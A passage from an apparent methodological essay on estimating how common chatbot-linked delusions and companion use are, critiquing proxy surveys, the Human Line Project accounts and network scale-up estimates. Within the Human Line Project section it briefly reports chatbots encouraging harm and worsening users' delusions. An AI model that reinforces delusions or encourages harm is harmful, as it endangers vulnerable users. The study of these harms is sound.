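|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,000 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 8,000 | 150 | 1.9% |
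| 1% | 50 | 39% |
| 1% | 150 | 78% |

For a very rare harm, the share of respondents who know someone affected is roughly the prevalence multiplied by the number of people each respondent knows. If a condition affects one person in 8,000 and each respondent knows 150 people, about 1.9% would report knowing someone affected. Reading that figure as the prevalence would give an estimate about 150 times too high.

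Asking about more people picks up more true cases, but it also gives each respondent more chances to be wrong. If respondents have a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly thinking that any given acquaintance has had a chatbot delusion, 14% of those with 150 acquaintances will wrongly say "yes".

A researcher can also solve the formula for p, which gives p = 1 − (1 − share)^(1/d), but only if they know d. A respondent asked about "someone you know" might think of five close friends or of everyone they went to school with.

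### The school survey behind the 42%

The best-known figure of this kind comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group. It surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 online between June and August 2025. In *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) report that 42% said they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion in the past school year. The figure was also 42% for mental health support and for escaping real life, and 19% for a romantic relationship.

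Others have changed the wording when repeating this result. Moore and colleagues give the 42% as the share who "had an AI companion" or knew someone who did. Having an AI companion sounds more lasting than using AI as a friend at some point during the year. The change from "a friend" to "someone they know" also matters, because people have far more acquaintances than friends. If students answered for themselves and five friends, 42% would imply a prevalence of about 9%, compared with about 0.4% if they answered for themselves and 150 acquaintances.

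Some press coverage made clear that the figures included people the students knew. K-12 Dive wrote that students "or their friends" had used AI in these ways, and the headline of Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) continues "or knows someone who has". Newser's *High-School Kids Are Dating AI Now* left out the friends and reported that 42% of students had used AI for companionship themselves. mitú's *One in Five Teens Admit to Dating An AI Chatbot* did the same with the 19% figure.

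How far wrong that is depends on how many friends the students had in mind:

| Friends each student answered for | Implied use as friend or companion | Implied romantic relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 19% |
| 1 | 24% | 10% |
| 3 | 13% | 5% |
| 5 | 9% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 2% |
| 20 | 3% | 1% |

These figures assume that friends are no more alike than strangers, which is surely false. Teenagers who use companions probably have friends who use them too, so the "yes" answers cluster in the same groups and the true prevalence is higher than the table implies. If every circle of friends contained either only users or only non-users, the true prevalence would be 42%. It would also be higher than the table implies if some teenagers hide their use from friends, and lower if some "yes" answers are based on false rumours.

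A Pew survey that asked teenagers only about themselves gives a rough check. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. If 12% is also the true rate for mental health support, the formula gives 42% when each student answers for about three friends. Three friends seems plausible, so the two surveys may well agree, although they differ in their questions, the ages of respondents and the periods covered.

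Another question in the school survey was closer to measuring serious dependence. Sixteen percent of students said that they or someone they knew had used a chatbot so much for personal reasons that it hurt their studies. Unlike the earlier question, this one was about "someone they know". If each student answered for themselves and 20 others, the implied prevalence is 0.8%, and with 150 others it is about 0.1%.

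Comparisons between groups have a similar weakness. Laird and colleagues found that 32% of students who reported many uses of AI at their school also reported a romantic relationship with AI, either their own or a friend's, compared with 9% of those who reported few or no uses at school. Heavy use in class may encourage such relationships, but students who notice more of what happens at school may also notice more of what their friends do.

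### How much proxies know

Proxy answers are easy to turn into an estimate because each is about one person, but the proxy may not know the answer. Pew also surveyed the teenagers' parents, and *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares the two sets of answers. While 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, only 51% of parents said their teenager did. Even if all of those parents were right, they identified only about four-fifths of the users. Another 18% of parents said their teenager did not use chatbots, and about three in ten weren't sure.

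Parents probably know less about their teenager's more private uses of a chatbot than about whether the teenager uses one at all, which is hardly a secret. Only 18% of parents were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, so teenagers have a reason not to mention it.

Crime surveys have used proxies for longer. The federal crime survey accepts a parent's answers for a child of 12 or 13 if the parent refuses to let the child take part or the child can't respond. In 2000 Cantor and Lynch described a pilot test for that survey in which people answering for themselves reported far more crimes than proxies did for them.

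A more recent test had a better result. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Update on the NCVS Instrument Redesign* (2022) describes video interviews with parents and their children aged 12 to 17, in which separate interviewers asked both the same questions at the same time. The interviewers told each that the other might get different questions, so that neither could infer from a long interview that the other had answered "yes". According to the Office of Justice Programs, the parents' answers produced estimates of victimisation comparable to the children's own, with some variation by type of crime and age.

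That result may overstate how much parents know about crimes against their children. The researchers recruited families mainly through Facebook advertisements. Parents first filled in a form about whether their child had been a victim of crime, and the researchers used these forms to select extra victims. The sample therefore probably over-represented crimes that parents already knew about and under-represented crimes that children had kept to themselves.

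Similar totals can also hide disagreement about individuals. If 20 of 100 parents report a crime and 20 of their 100 children do too, the estimates match, even if parent and child both report one in only ten families. This is acceptable for estimating prevalence as long as the errors continue to cancel out, but they might not for a different harm or age group.

Psychiatric epidemiologists use a related design called the family history method, in which one relative describes the mental illnesses of others in the family. Relatives tend to miss real illnesses, especially untreated ones, more often than they report illnesses that don't exist. But when a harm is rare, a few false reports can still outnumber the true ones, as with direct questions.

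### Confidantes and selective disclosure

Researchers who estimate how common abortion is in countries that restrict it have tried asking women about their friends, because many women will not tell an interviewer about their own abortions. Sedgh and Keogh (2019) describe several versions of this approach in *Novel approaches to estimating abortion incidence*. In the best-friend method, each woman answers for one best friend. In anonymous third-party reporting, she answers for every woman who would confide in her, so the result depends on her listing all of them. When researchers tried this in Burkina Faso, women had 1.7 confidantes on average.

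Sedgh and Keogh proposed a compromise in which each respondent thinks of up to three women aged 15 to 49 with whom she exchanges secrets. She then says whether each has had an abortion in, for example, the past three years. Dividing the number of abortions by the number of confidantes, and then by three, gives a yearly rate. If 1,000 respondents reported 102 abortions among 1,700 confidantes over three years, the rate would be 20 abortions per 1,000 women a year.

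This method is less vulnerable to the double counting that affects "someone you know" questions, because the researcher knows how many confidantes the answers cover. But women may confide only in friends who are unlikely to disapprove (selective disclosure), so a respondent who opposes abortion may wrongly report that none of her friends has had one. Sedgh and Keogh suggest checking for this by comparing the abortion rates reported by respondents with permissive attitudes and those with negative ones.

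The researchers would also correct for secrecy by asking respondents who have had an abortion whether they told their own confidantes. If half did, the researchers would double the estimate. But this correction relies on women who are willing to tell the interviewer about their abortion, and they are probably the ones who told their friends.

Suppose 100 women have had an abortion, of whom 40 are fairly open about it and 60 are secretive. Eighty percent of the open women told a confidante, and so did 20% of the secretive ones, so confidantes know about 44 abortions. If only the open women admit their abortions to the interviewer, the researcher will conclude that 80% of women who have an abortion tell a confidante. Dividing 44 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 55, but the true number is 100.

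Some respondents won't know whether a confidante has had an abortion. Sedgh and Keogh would leave those confidantes out, arguing that this makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Pew's survey of parents suggests that leaving out uncertain answers can cause bias. Excluding the parents who weren't sure would raise the share who said their teenager used chatbots from 51% to 74%, ten points above what teenagers reported. Parents who weren't sure were apparently less likely to have a teenager who used chatbots.

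Sedgh and Keogh expected the confidante method to undercount moderately and direct questions to undercount severely, but they based this ranking on judgement, not measurement.

The method also assumes that women who have had an abortion are as likely as others to be named as a confidante. The equivalent assumption may fail for chatbot harms, because people who depend heavily on a chatbot may have stopped seeing their friends, and then fewer respondents will name them. If respondents name them half as often as other people, the survey's estimate will be half the true rate, even if everyone named has told their friends about their dependence.

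Deluded people may talk about a delusion constantly, but they present it as a discovery or a threat rather than confiding it as a secret. Whether a listener reports it depends on whether they recognize it as a delusion. Asking people who are still deluded whether they have told a friend about their delusions would reveal little. Asking people who have recovered might work better.

### The accounts gathered by the Human Line Project

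The Human Line Project, a support group founded by Etienne Brisson, has collected the largest published set of second-hand reports about chatbot harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses responses to forms on the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Brisson is a co-author, but researchers at King's College London did the coding and analysis independently.

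The initial data contained 137 first-hand and 100 second-hand responses. Removing duplicates, blank forms and accounts with too little detail left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand responses. Of the 90 people who wrote about someone else, 40 were parents, siblings or other first-degree relatives, 27 were partners and 8 were friends. The rest were former partners, in-laws and others. A person and their mother could each have sent in an account of the same episode, and such a pair would be hard to spot because the project removed identifying details before passing on the data.

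Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account and recorded what it mentioned. They judged delusions to be present in 102 of the 185 accounts, or 55%. Before a third rater settled disagreements, the pairs had agreed about delusions in 71% of accounts. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.52, which is only moderate. Short accounts written after the event often left out how firmly the person held the belief.

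The two groups of accounts differed greatly on some points and hardly at all on others:

| Mentioned in the account | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| First episode of a new mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
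| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Used chatbot for emotional support or mental health | 30.5% | 5.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

The form for second-hand accounts included a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships. It also listed "isolation" among the harms, so a relative could report it by ticking a box. The 84% may be accurate, but people mention something more often when prompted, so the figure alone doesn't show that relatives notice isolation that the isolated person overlooks.

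That form had no direct question about insight, so the gap on loss of insight is more informative. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in the middle of a delusional episode are less likely to recognise or report it. The way the accounts were collected almost guarantees such a gap, because anyone who writes in to say that a chatbot harmed them has at least some insight, whereas relatives could also write about people who still saw nothing wrong.

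Another explanation is that relatives write only about the most severe or conspicuous cases. Hospital admissions suggest this isn't the main reason, since they were about equally common in both groups, at roughly one in five. Involuntary admissions were also similar, at 8% and 9%. However, only second-hand accounts can describe a death, and four of them described a suicide.

The gap on new mental illness deserves the least weight. The second-hand form had no question about earlier diagnoses, and only 9% of second-hand accounts mentioned one, compared with 55% of first-hand accounts. An illness may look new to a relative, or to a rater reading the relative's account, because nobody mentioned an earlier diagnosis.

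The groups also contain different people. The median age was 30 in first-hand accounts and 38 in second-hand accounts, and 12 of the 13 people under 18 were in the first-hand group. The differences in the table therefore cannot measure how accurate relatives are. Researchers would need accounts of the same episode from both the person and a relative to measure that. Chat logs would also help, and some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied came through the Human Line Project.

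None of these percentages is a prevalence, as Morrin and colleagues state. The 55% with delusions is a share of the reports people chose to send in, and it would be the same whether the world had 1,000 such cases or a million.

### Clinicians as informants

Clinicians should be better than relatives at recognising a delusion, and they meet many more people who have one. In January and February 2026, the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members about AI psychosis and received 97 responses. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that 31 of the 93 who answered the first question (one in three) had encountered a case.

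It is not clear what these 31 people had encountered. Members were asked whether they had treated any cases in which AI or chatbots influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms, but the published summary describes the 31 as having met, directly or through a close colleague, someone who used AI for mental health purposes. That description would include a patient who asked ChatGPT for breathing exercises, even if the chatbot did not influence the patient's beliefs or symptoms.

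Even with a clear question, the result would have the same flaw as "someone you know", because each clinician answers for a whole caseload. If respondents had each seen 100 patients, the formula converts one in three clinicians to about 0.4% of patients. With 500 patients each, the rate falls to 0.08%, and if each respondent also answered for five colleagues with 500 patients each, it falls to about 0.014%. This last figure nearly matches the rate in the Vanderbilt records, but only because of the caseloads assumed here.

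These sums also treat each patient as having one clinician. A patient in crisis may see an emergency doctor, a ward psychiatrist and a therapist, and all three can truthfully report having treated a case. Members of a society for digital psychiatry are probably more alert to chatbots than other clinicians, and those with a case to describe may have been keener to respond. Patients of psychiatric services are also far more likely to have psychosis than the general public. A more useful survey would ask clinicians how many new patients they assessed in the past month, and how many of those patients had a delusion that a chatbot had worsened.

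Even trained clinicians may not hear about a chatbot harm. Nofziger (2016) compared what child protection caseworkers reported about children's exposure to violence with what the children reported themselves. The two differed more for boys than for girls, and more for young children and teenagers. Nofziger recommended more training in building rapport, and ways for children to report without a face-to-face interview. Patients may similarly keep quiet about a chatbot if they expect the clinician to disapprove, or if nobody asks.

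### When a relative sees more, and when less

Relatives are most useful for reporting changes in behaviour that the affected person doesn't recognise as a problem. Delusions with lost insight are the clearest example. Mania is probably another, since it appeared in 12% of the second-hand accounts and 5% of the first-hand ones. A partner can often tell when someone stopped sleeping or seeing friends, while the person may remember only an exciting month of work. If someone has died, relatives may be the only people left to ask.

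Family and friends know much less about a person's thoughts, motives and private conversations. In the Human Line Project's accounts, relatives seldom mentioned why the person had used the chatbot, whether the use felt compulsive or whether the chatbot had encouraged harm. Suicidal thoughts can leave no outward sign, and many people hide a romantic companion from their partner. For these harms, asking the person anonymously is likely to find more cases than asking the family.

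Relatives are also poor judges of cause. They may notice the heavy chatbot use and the delusion in the same week, even if the illness began months earlier and the heavy use was one of its first symptoms. A researcher can ask them when each change began, which is easier to answer than whether the chatbot caused the delusion.

How much relatives can see also changes as the harm goes on. A family may notice quickly when someone starts missing dinners to talk to a chatbot. If that person then moves out and stops answering calls, the family may know only that they have lost touch.

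## The network scale-up method and its use on AI psychosis

Network scale-up applies the friend count from the imaginary school to a real population. Respondents say how many people they know in a hidden group, and the researcher divides their combined answer by the number of people they know altogether:

estimated size = (hidden-group members known ÷ all people known) × population

In an example from Feehan and Salganik's *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (2016), respondents know 100,000 people in total, 5,000 of whom inject drugs. The estimated share of the population that injects drugs is therefore 5%, which would be 50,000 people in a city of one million.

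The method suits rare harms because each interview covers many people. If a harm affects one person in 8,000, a direct survey of 5,000 people will most likely contain one case or none. If each of the 5,000 knows 150 people and notices every case among them, they will report about 94 cases. Respondents also don't have to admit to anything about themselves.

The anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and the oceanographer Peter Killworth developed the method with several colleagues. Bernard's group proposed it in 1989 to estimate how many people had died in the 1985 Mexico City earthquake (Laga, Vogel and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Aggregated Relational Data Models with Simple Diagnostics*). Researchers have since used it to count people who inject drugs, sex workers, and Italian children who have choked on something.

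### How many people a respondent knows

The estimate depends on degree, the number of people each respondent knows. If researchers assume a degree twice the true one, they halve the estimate. They therefore have to define "knowing" and then measure degree. In most studies, two people know each other if each would recognise the other as an acquaintance and they have been in contact in the past two years.

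Few people could say how many acquaintances they have by that definition, so researchers usually ask how many people they know in groups whose size is on record, such as widowers or doctors. This is the known-population method, and the standard number of groups is about 20. Suppose that the groups together make up 2% of a country's population, and a respondent knows six people in them. If the respondent's acquaintances are typical of the country, those six are about 2% of the respondent's acquaintances, so the respondent's degree is about 300.

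Killworth, McCarty and colleagues (1998), in *Estimation of Seroprevalence, Rape, and Homelessness in the United States*, asked a national sample about 29 groups of known size and three of unknown size. They estimated that 800,000 Americans had HIV, 526,000 were homeless and 194,000 women had been raped in the previous 12 months. The HIV figure was close to medical estimates, the homelessness figure was within the range of published ones, and the rape figure was in the middle of the published range. But the published rape figures disagreed with each other, so falling within their range is a much weaker test than matching one reliable count.

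The quoted margins of error, such as plus or minus 43,000 for HIV, are also too narrow. They account for sampling error but not for the possibility that respondents don't know which of their acquaintances have HIV.

### What has to be true

The basic estimator relies on three assumptions. One is random mixing, which means that members of the hidden group are as likely as anyone else to be among a respondent's acquaintances. Researchers call violations of this assumption barrier effects. For example, when Kadushin, Killworth and colleagues (2006) estimated heroin use in 14 American communities, they found that drug users tended to know other drug users.

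Respondents must also know which of their acquaintances belong to the group. Transmission error occurs when this information hasn't reached them. Finally, respondents must recall and count their acquaintances accurately. They tend to undercount the people they know in large groups, for reasons that are still unclear.

All three assumptions look doubtful for chatbot delusions. Someone who has withdrawn to talk to a chatbot may have few acquaintances left, and they may think he is busy with a project. A respondent may forget an odd conversation from months ago, or remember it and wrongly call it psychosis.

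### Reports made and reports received

Feehan and Salganik worked out how much these failures matter, starting from the fact that the total number of reports made across a population must equal the total number received. When one person reports another as a drug injector, the first makes a report and the second receives one.

Suppose for now that nobody wrongly reports a person who doesn't inject drugs. Then injectors receive all of the reports, and the total is the number of injectors multiplied by the average number of reports each receives. Turning this round gives the size of the group:

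size of hidden group = total reports made ÷ average reports received per member

If the adults of a town would make 600 reports about people who inject drugs, and an average of 12 adults would report each injector, the town has 600 / 12 = 50 injectors. This holds however people choose their friends and however secretive the injectors are, since secrecy reduces the 600 and the 12 in the same proportion.

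The 12 is the injectors' average visibility, which is the average number of people who know that an injector belongs to the hidden group and would report it. The basic estimator replaces it with the number of adults that an average resident knows. If that number is 30, the basic estimate is 600 ÷ 30, or only 20 injectors. This estimate would be right if injectors had as many acquaintances as everyone else and all of those acquaintances would report them.

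Feehan and Salganik split the difference between the two answers into three factors, and added a fourth for false reports. For a survey of adults, they are:

| Factor | Definition |
|---|---|
| Frame ratio, φ | The average number of adults an adult knows, divided by the average number of adults that anyone in the population knows |
| Degree ratio, δ | The average number of adults a hidden-group member knows, divided by the average number an adult knows |
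| True positive rate, τ | The share of ties between adults and hidden-group members that the adults would report |
| Precision of reports, η | The share of all reports that are about real members of the hidden group |

The corrected estimate is then:

true size = basic estimate × η ÷ (φ × δ × τ)

Suppose everyone in the town is an adult, so φ is 1. If injectors know 20 adults on average while other people know 30, δ is about 0.67. Twelve of those 20 would report them as injectors, so τ is 0.6. Dividing the basic estimate of 20 by 0.67 × 0.6 gives 50, the right answer. If a fifth of the 600 reports had been about people who don't inject drugs, η would be 0.8 and the estimate would fall to 40.

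In a real population, φ is usually above 1 because adults know more adults than children do. Researchers can remove this factor by asking adults only about other adults and scaling up to the adult population. The other factors are harder to handle. Small networks and secrecy make the basic estimate too low, while false reports make it too high. An estimate can therefore be about right because large errors happen to cancel out.

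There is good evidence that δ can be well below 1. *Estimating and Correcting Degree Ratio Bias in the Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Kunke and colleagues, 2024) cites interviews from the 1990s in which people with HIV and people on dialysis had networks about two-thirds the average size. Even if every acquaintance knew about the condition and reported it accurately, the basic estimate for those groups would be about a third too low.

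### The game of contacts

To measure τ, researchers have to ask members of the hidden group which of their acquaintances know they belong to it. Few people could say how many of their acquaintances would report them to an interviewer, so Salganik, Mello and colleagues broke the question into smaller ones and turned it into a game in *The Game of Contacts*.

A player draws a card with a first name on it, such as Sebastião, and says how many people they know with that name. For each one, the player puts a toy block in one of four areas on a board, depending on whether that Sebastião uses drugs and whether he knows that the player uses them. After 24 names, the researcher has something close to a random sample of the player's contacts. The game usually took about 11 minutes, and 293 of the 294 people who started it finished.

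The players were heavy drug users in Curitiba, a Brazilian city of 1.8 million people. They placed 4,173 blocks, and the researchers estimated that 76% of contacts knew about the player's drug use. The figure was 88% among contacts who used drugs themselves and only about 60% among the rest. The overall figure is high because more than half of the players' contacts used drugs.

That matters for chatbot delusions, because people who have them probably don't spend their time with others who do, so the 60% is a better guide than the 76%, though still a rough one. *Network Scale-Up Correction Factors for Population Size Estimation* (Maghsoudi, Baneshi and colleagues, 2014) found that in Iran, 54% of the contacts of people who injected drugs knew about the drug use, and 45% of the contacts of sex workers knew about the sex work. *Estimating the Social Visibility of Abortions in Uganda and Ethiopia*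 describes a trial of the game for abortion, which people can hide much more easily than heavy drug use.

The game measures what players think others know about them. People tend to overestimate how much others can tell about them, which would make τ too high and the corrected estimate too low. The most secretive drug users may also have refused to take part, with the same effect. Salganik and colleagues argue that researchers should usually correct for secrecy anyway, since a partial correction is better than none.

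For chatbot delusions, the players would have to be people who have recovered, and the board would have to record what each contact knew during the episode.

### Heavy drug users in Curitiba

The same city was the site of the most informative test of the method. Salganik, Fazito and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Network Scale-up Estimates for Groups Most at Risk of HIV/AIDS*, produced five estimates of the share of residents who were heavy drug users:

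| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, 2004 | 0.3% | 0 to 0.7% |
| Direct questions, 2010 | 0.6% | 0 to 1.6% |
| Treatment records | 0.6% | 0.3 to 3.2% |
| Basic scale-up | 3.3% | 2.7 to 4.1% |
| Generalised scale-up | 6.3% | 4.5 to 8.0% |

The estimate from treatment records uses a multiplier. A drug treatment programme had 423 heavy users enrolled, and 3.7% of a separate sample of heavy users were in the programme, so the city should have about 11,500 heavy users.

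For the basic scale-up estimate, 500 adults reported knowing 3,075 heavy drug users among an estimated 92,003 acquaintances, or about six heavy users among 184 acquaintances each. The generalised estimate, which corrects for secrecy and for drug users' smaller networks, is nearly twice the basic one. This implies that δ × τ was about 0.53. If τ was 0.76, as in the game, heavy users' networks were about 70% of the average size.

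It isn't clear which of these figures is most accurate. The lower ones are probably too low, because people deny drug use and heavy users are hard to find at home. Wealthier users may have avoided both the free treatment programme and the researchers' sample, in which case the multiplier estimate leaves them out.

The scale-up figures could be too high because respondents may have counted people who didn't meet the study's definition of heavy drug use, a problem Salganik and colleagues call drug use inflation. The study defined heavy use as taking illegal drugs other than marijuana more than 25 times in six months. A respondent who knows that a cousin "does drugs" is unlikely to know whether the cousin meets that definition, and may report him anyway. In an earlier Brazilian survey, almost half of respondents thought that a person who had used marijuana once or twice in their life was at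 severe risk. Interviewers may also have shortened the question, although leaving out each interviewer in turn made little difference to the result.

The generalised estimator corrects for missed cases but not for false ones. If false reports alone explained the gap between 6.3% and 0.6%, about nine in ten reports would have to be wrong, which seems too many even with such a strict definition. It is more likely that false reports raise one estimate and denial lowers the other, which would put the true figure between the two.

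The researchers also asked about 20 groups of known size, such as city employees and women who had given birth in the past year. Most of the estimates were reasonable, but they were generally too high for small groups and too low for large ones. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 25% of the time. Feehan and Salganik later recommended a better way to calculate the intervals, but found that it still didn't work very well.

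Kadushin and colleagues had similar success with groups of known size. In their survey of 5,892 people, the average ratio between the known sizes and the estimates was 0.943. This is good evidence that people can count their acquaintances, but much weaker evidence for estimates of heroin use, because city employees and new mothers, unlike heroin users, have no reason to hide.

### What newer statistical work changes

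Most recent work improves the measurement of degree. The 2024 paper by Laga, Kunke and colleagues estimates δ without interviewing the hidden group. For each group of known size, the researchers measure how steeply the number of members that respondents know rises with the respondents' degree. They then relate that slope to the error in the group's estimated size and apply the same relationship to the hidden group. In one simulation this removed 97% of the average error, but the simulated data followed the method's own assumptions. The slope would also be very uncertain for a condition so rare that nearly every respondent reports knowing no one who has it.

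*Survey-Based Estimation of Probe Group Sizes in the Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, 2025) addresses a different problem, that official group sizes may not match the groups respondents have in mind. For example, Jordan's official count of physicians at the Ministry of Health includes vets and dentists, whom few respondents would think of as physicians. Laga therefore estimated the size of such groups by asking respondents whether they belonged to them, and checked the results against official statistics. Estimates of degree can also be very uncertain. In one Jordanian governorate in the survey, average degree was 430 people, with a 95% interval from 55 to 1,605.

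Laga, Vogel and colleagues offer quick checks on whether a statistical model fits the data, so researchers don't have to fit every candidate model. On a large Ukrainian survey, one of the simpler models took about 11 minutes to fit and a more complex one took a week. The checks don't cover Feehan and Salganik's generalised estimator, which relies on how the samples are drawn rather than on a model of who knows whom.

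*Error Bounds for the Network Scale-Up Method* (Díaz-Aranda, Champati and colleagues, 2024) proves how wrong an estimate can be even if everyone answers perfectly. For example, a population of 201 could consist of 100 people who all know each other, one friend of each whom nobody else knows, and a local celebrity whom all 100 know.

Suppose that only the celebrity has a hidden condition. Each of the 100 then reports knowing one case, and nobody else reports any. The reports would be the same if the celebrity were healthy and all 100 of the private friends had the condition, so no calculation from these answers can distinguish one case from 100. Any estimate will be wrong by a factor of at least ten in one of the two situations.

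Real networks are not constructed to produce misleading estimates, and Díaz-Aranda and colleagues also showed that a fairly small sample is enough when people form ties at random, although the sample has to grow as the condition becomes rarer. The example shows why researchers need to know how visible the affected people are, since many reports could come from a few conspicuous cases or many obscure ones. The example does not cover false reports, because the proofs assume there are none.

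### A blogger's survey of readers

In August 2025, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used a version of network scale-up to estimate how common AI psychosis is, and described his method and results in *In Search Of AI Psychosis* on Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to take a survey without telling them the topic, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to respond, and received 4,156 responses.

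The main question was whether the respondent, or anyone among their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7% of respondents said yes, and they reported 77 cases in total because a few knew of more than one.

Alexander assumed that the average respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends, for a total of 150 close contacts. The 4,156 respondents were therefore reporting on 623,400 people. Dividing this by the 77 cases gives about one case per 8,000 people. Since language models had been popular for only about a year, Alexander treated this as a yearly incidence, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000.

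That last step is doubtful because ChatGPT had been available since late 2022 and the question did not limit answers to the past year. If the cases had built up over two years, the yearly incidence would be about 1 in 16,000. It is safer to treat 1 in 8,000 as the share of people who had ever shown noticeable signs by August 2025.

To check the method, Alexander asked how many of the same close people had an identical twin or were called Michael. The survey gave 0.3% for twins, against a known rate of 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, against 1.3% in the United States.

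Respondents also described the cases, and 66 descriptions were clear enough for Alexander to classify:

| Alexander's classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness before using AI | 19 |
| Had major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factors, and had become somewhat eccentric | 16 |
| No known risk factors, and had become fully psychotic | 6 |
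| Did not seem psychotic, for example treated AI as a romantic partner | 6 |

Six of the 60 cases outside the last row (10%) were people with no known risk factors who had become fully psychotic. Alexander therefore took a tenth of the looser figure and estimated a strict incidence of 1 in 100,000 a year.

### Alexander's caveats

Alexander acknowledged that some people may develop AI psychosis without their friends finding out, so the figure covers only cases severe enough for friends to notice. This restriction is reasonable, but friends can miss severe cases too. A person can be severely ill for three weeks and tell only a spouse, and many of their 100 closest friends may not speak to them in that time.

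Readers of Astral Codex Ten are also unusual. Alexander thought they used AI more than most people and were more open to strange ideas, which might raise their risk, but were also richer, better educated and more knowledgeable about AI. He called the overall effect "a wash" and thought readers' friends and family were probably more typical. Nobody has measured whether these differences cancel out. Rates for Americans and non-Americans were similar, which is weak evidence against large differences between countries.

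Two readers might also have reported the same person. Alexander thought this unlikely because readers live all over the world. Double counting would largely cancel out anyway, as it did in the imaginary school, but it would make the estimate less precise.

The post defends its figure on the grounds that it was only meant to be right to within an order of magnitude, and that nobody else had tried to produce one at the time. Sampling error is certainly not the main problem, since with 77 reports it would only allow a range from about 1 in 6,500 to 1 in 10,000.

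### What the twins and Michaels can check

Asking about twins and people named Michael is the known-population method with two groups instead of 20. If Alexander had used the answers to estimate degree, he would have gotten about 112 close people per respondent from the twins and about 138 from the Michaels. His estimate for AI psychosis would then be between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 7,500. The 150 he assumed was a good guess, and an error in degree is unlikely to change the result much.

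However, these checks barely test whether people would know about a friend's AI psychosis. People know their friends' names and often know whether they have a twin, but they may not know that a friend spends the night discussing secret physics with a chatbot.

The checks also cannot detect a low rate of false reports, which could account for most of the reported cases of AI psychosis. If respondents wrongly judged one in 10,000 of their unaffected acquaintances to have it, they would make about 62 false reports, which is most of the 77. The same error rate for twins would raise the estimate by only about 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

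Twins and people called Michael are also spread unusually evenly across social circles. *Bayesian Modeling for Aggregated Relational Data* (Ward, Smith and Zheng, 2026) describes earlier research which found that people varied greatly in how many prisoners they knew, but much less in how many twins or Michaels. If AI psychosis is concentrated in certain social circles, as imprisonment is, the result will depend much more on who answers the survey. A blog's readers could know the right proportion of Michaels but several times too many or too few people with AI psychosis.

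The descriptions are better evidence. A respondent who clicked the wrong answer would be unlikely to then describe a friend's delusions, so most of the reports were about real people who worried someone. But 22 of the 66 people described were only eccentric or didn't seem psychotic at all. If a case has to involve psychosis, η is at most about two-thirds for these reports. If the chatbot also has to have caused the symptoms, η is lower still, because another 19 people were already ill.

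### How far the answer could move

Feehan and Salganik's factors make it possible to see how much these doubts matter. Nobody has measured them for AI psychosis, so the ranges used here are only illustrations. Suppose that affected people have between half as many close ties as others and just as many (δ from 0.5 to 1). Suppose also that between 20% and 90% of the people close to them would notice and report the illness (τ from 0.2 to 0.9), and that between 20% and 90% of reports are correct (η from 0.2 to 0.9). With φ set to 1, the estimate of 1 in 8,000 changes like this:

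| δ | τ | η | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 in 900 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 in 36,000 |

The highest rate is 40 times the lowest. Each requires all three factors to be at the ends of their ranges at once, which is unlikely, and the middle row is fairly close to Alexander's own figure. The true rate could still lie outside the table's range, which is not a confidence interval.

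A low δ is quite plausible, because relatives and friends often mentioned isolation to the Human Line Project. Alexander's definition of closeness makes this worse, because someone who stops answering messages may drop out of their friends' closest 100 while still counting those friends among their own. Feehan and Salganik require a definition of a tie that works in both directions, such as "knowing each other", and "100 closest friends" does not meet that requirement.

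Setting φ to 1 is convenient, but it hides another problem. Only readers of one blog could take this survey, so φ × δ is how likely an affected person is to be close to a reader, compared with anyone else. If readers' friends are heavy users of AI, affected people could easily be twice as likely as others to be close to a reader. The true rate in the general population would then be half of what the survey implied, and the last row of the table would become 1 in 72,000.

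The survey is more useful for ruling out high rates than low ones. If 1% of people had developed AI psychosis that was obvious to those around them, respondents should have reported thousands of cases, but they reported 77. Even if none of those reports were false, the answers would have to omit about 79 of every 80 cases, which is very hard to believe of a severe illness. But the survey can't similarly rule out a rate of 1 in 50,000, because a small share of mistaken judgements could have produced most of the reports.

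The strict figure, about 1 in 104,000, is much less reliable because it is based on only six cases among 623,400 people. Sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 280,000. Alexander put people in this group if the respondent did not mention any earlier illness or worrying behaviour. Respondents might not know about a friend's previous breakdown or heavy cannabis use, so some of the six may belong in other groups.

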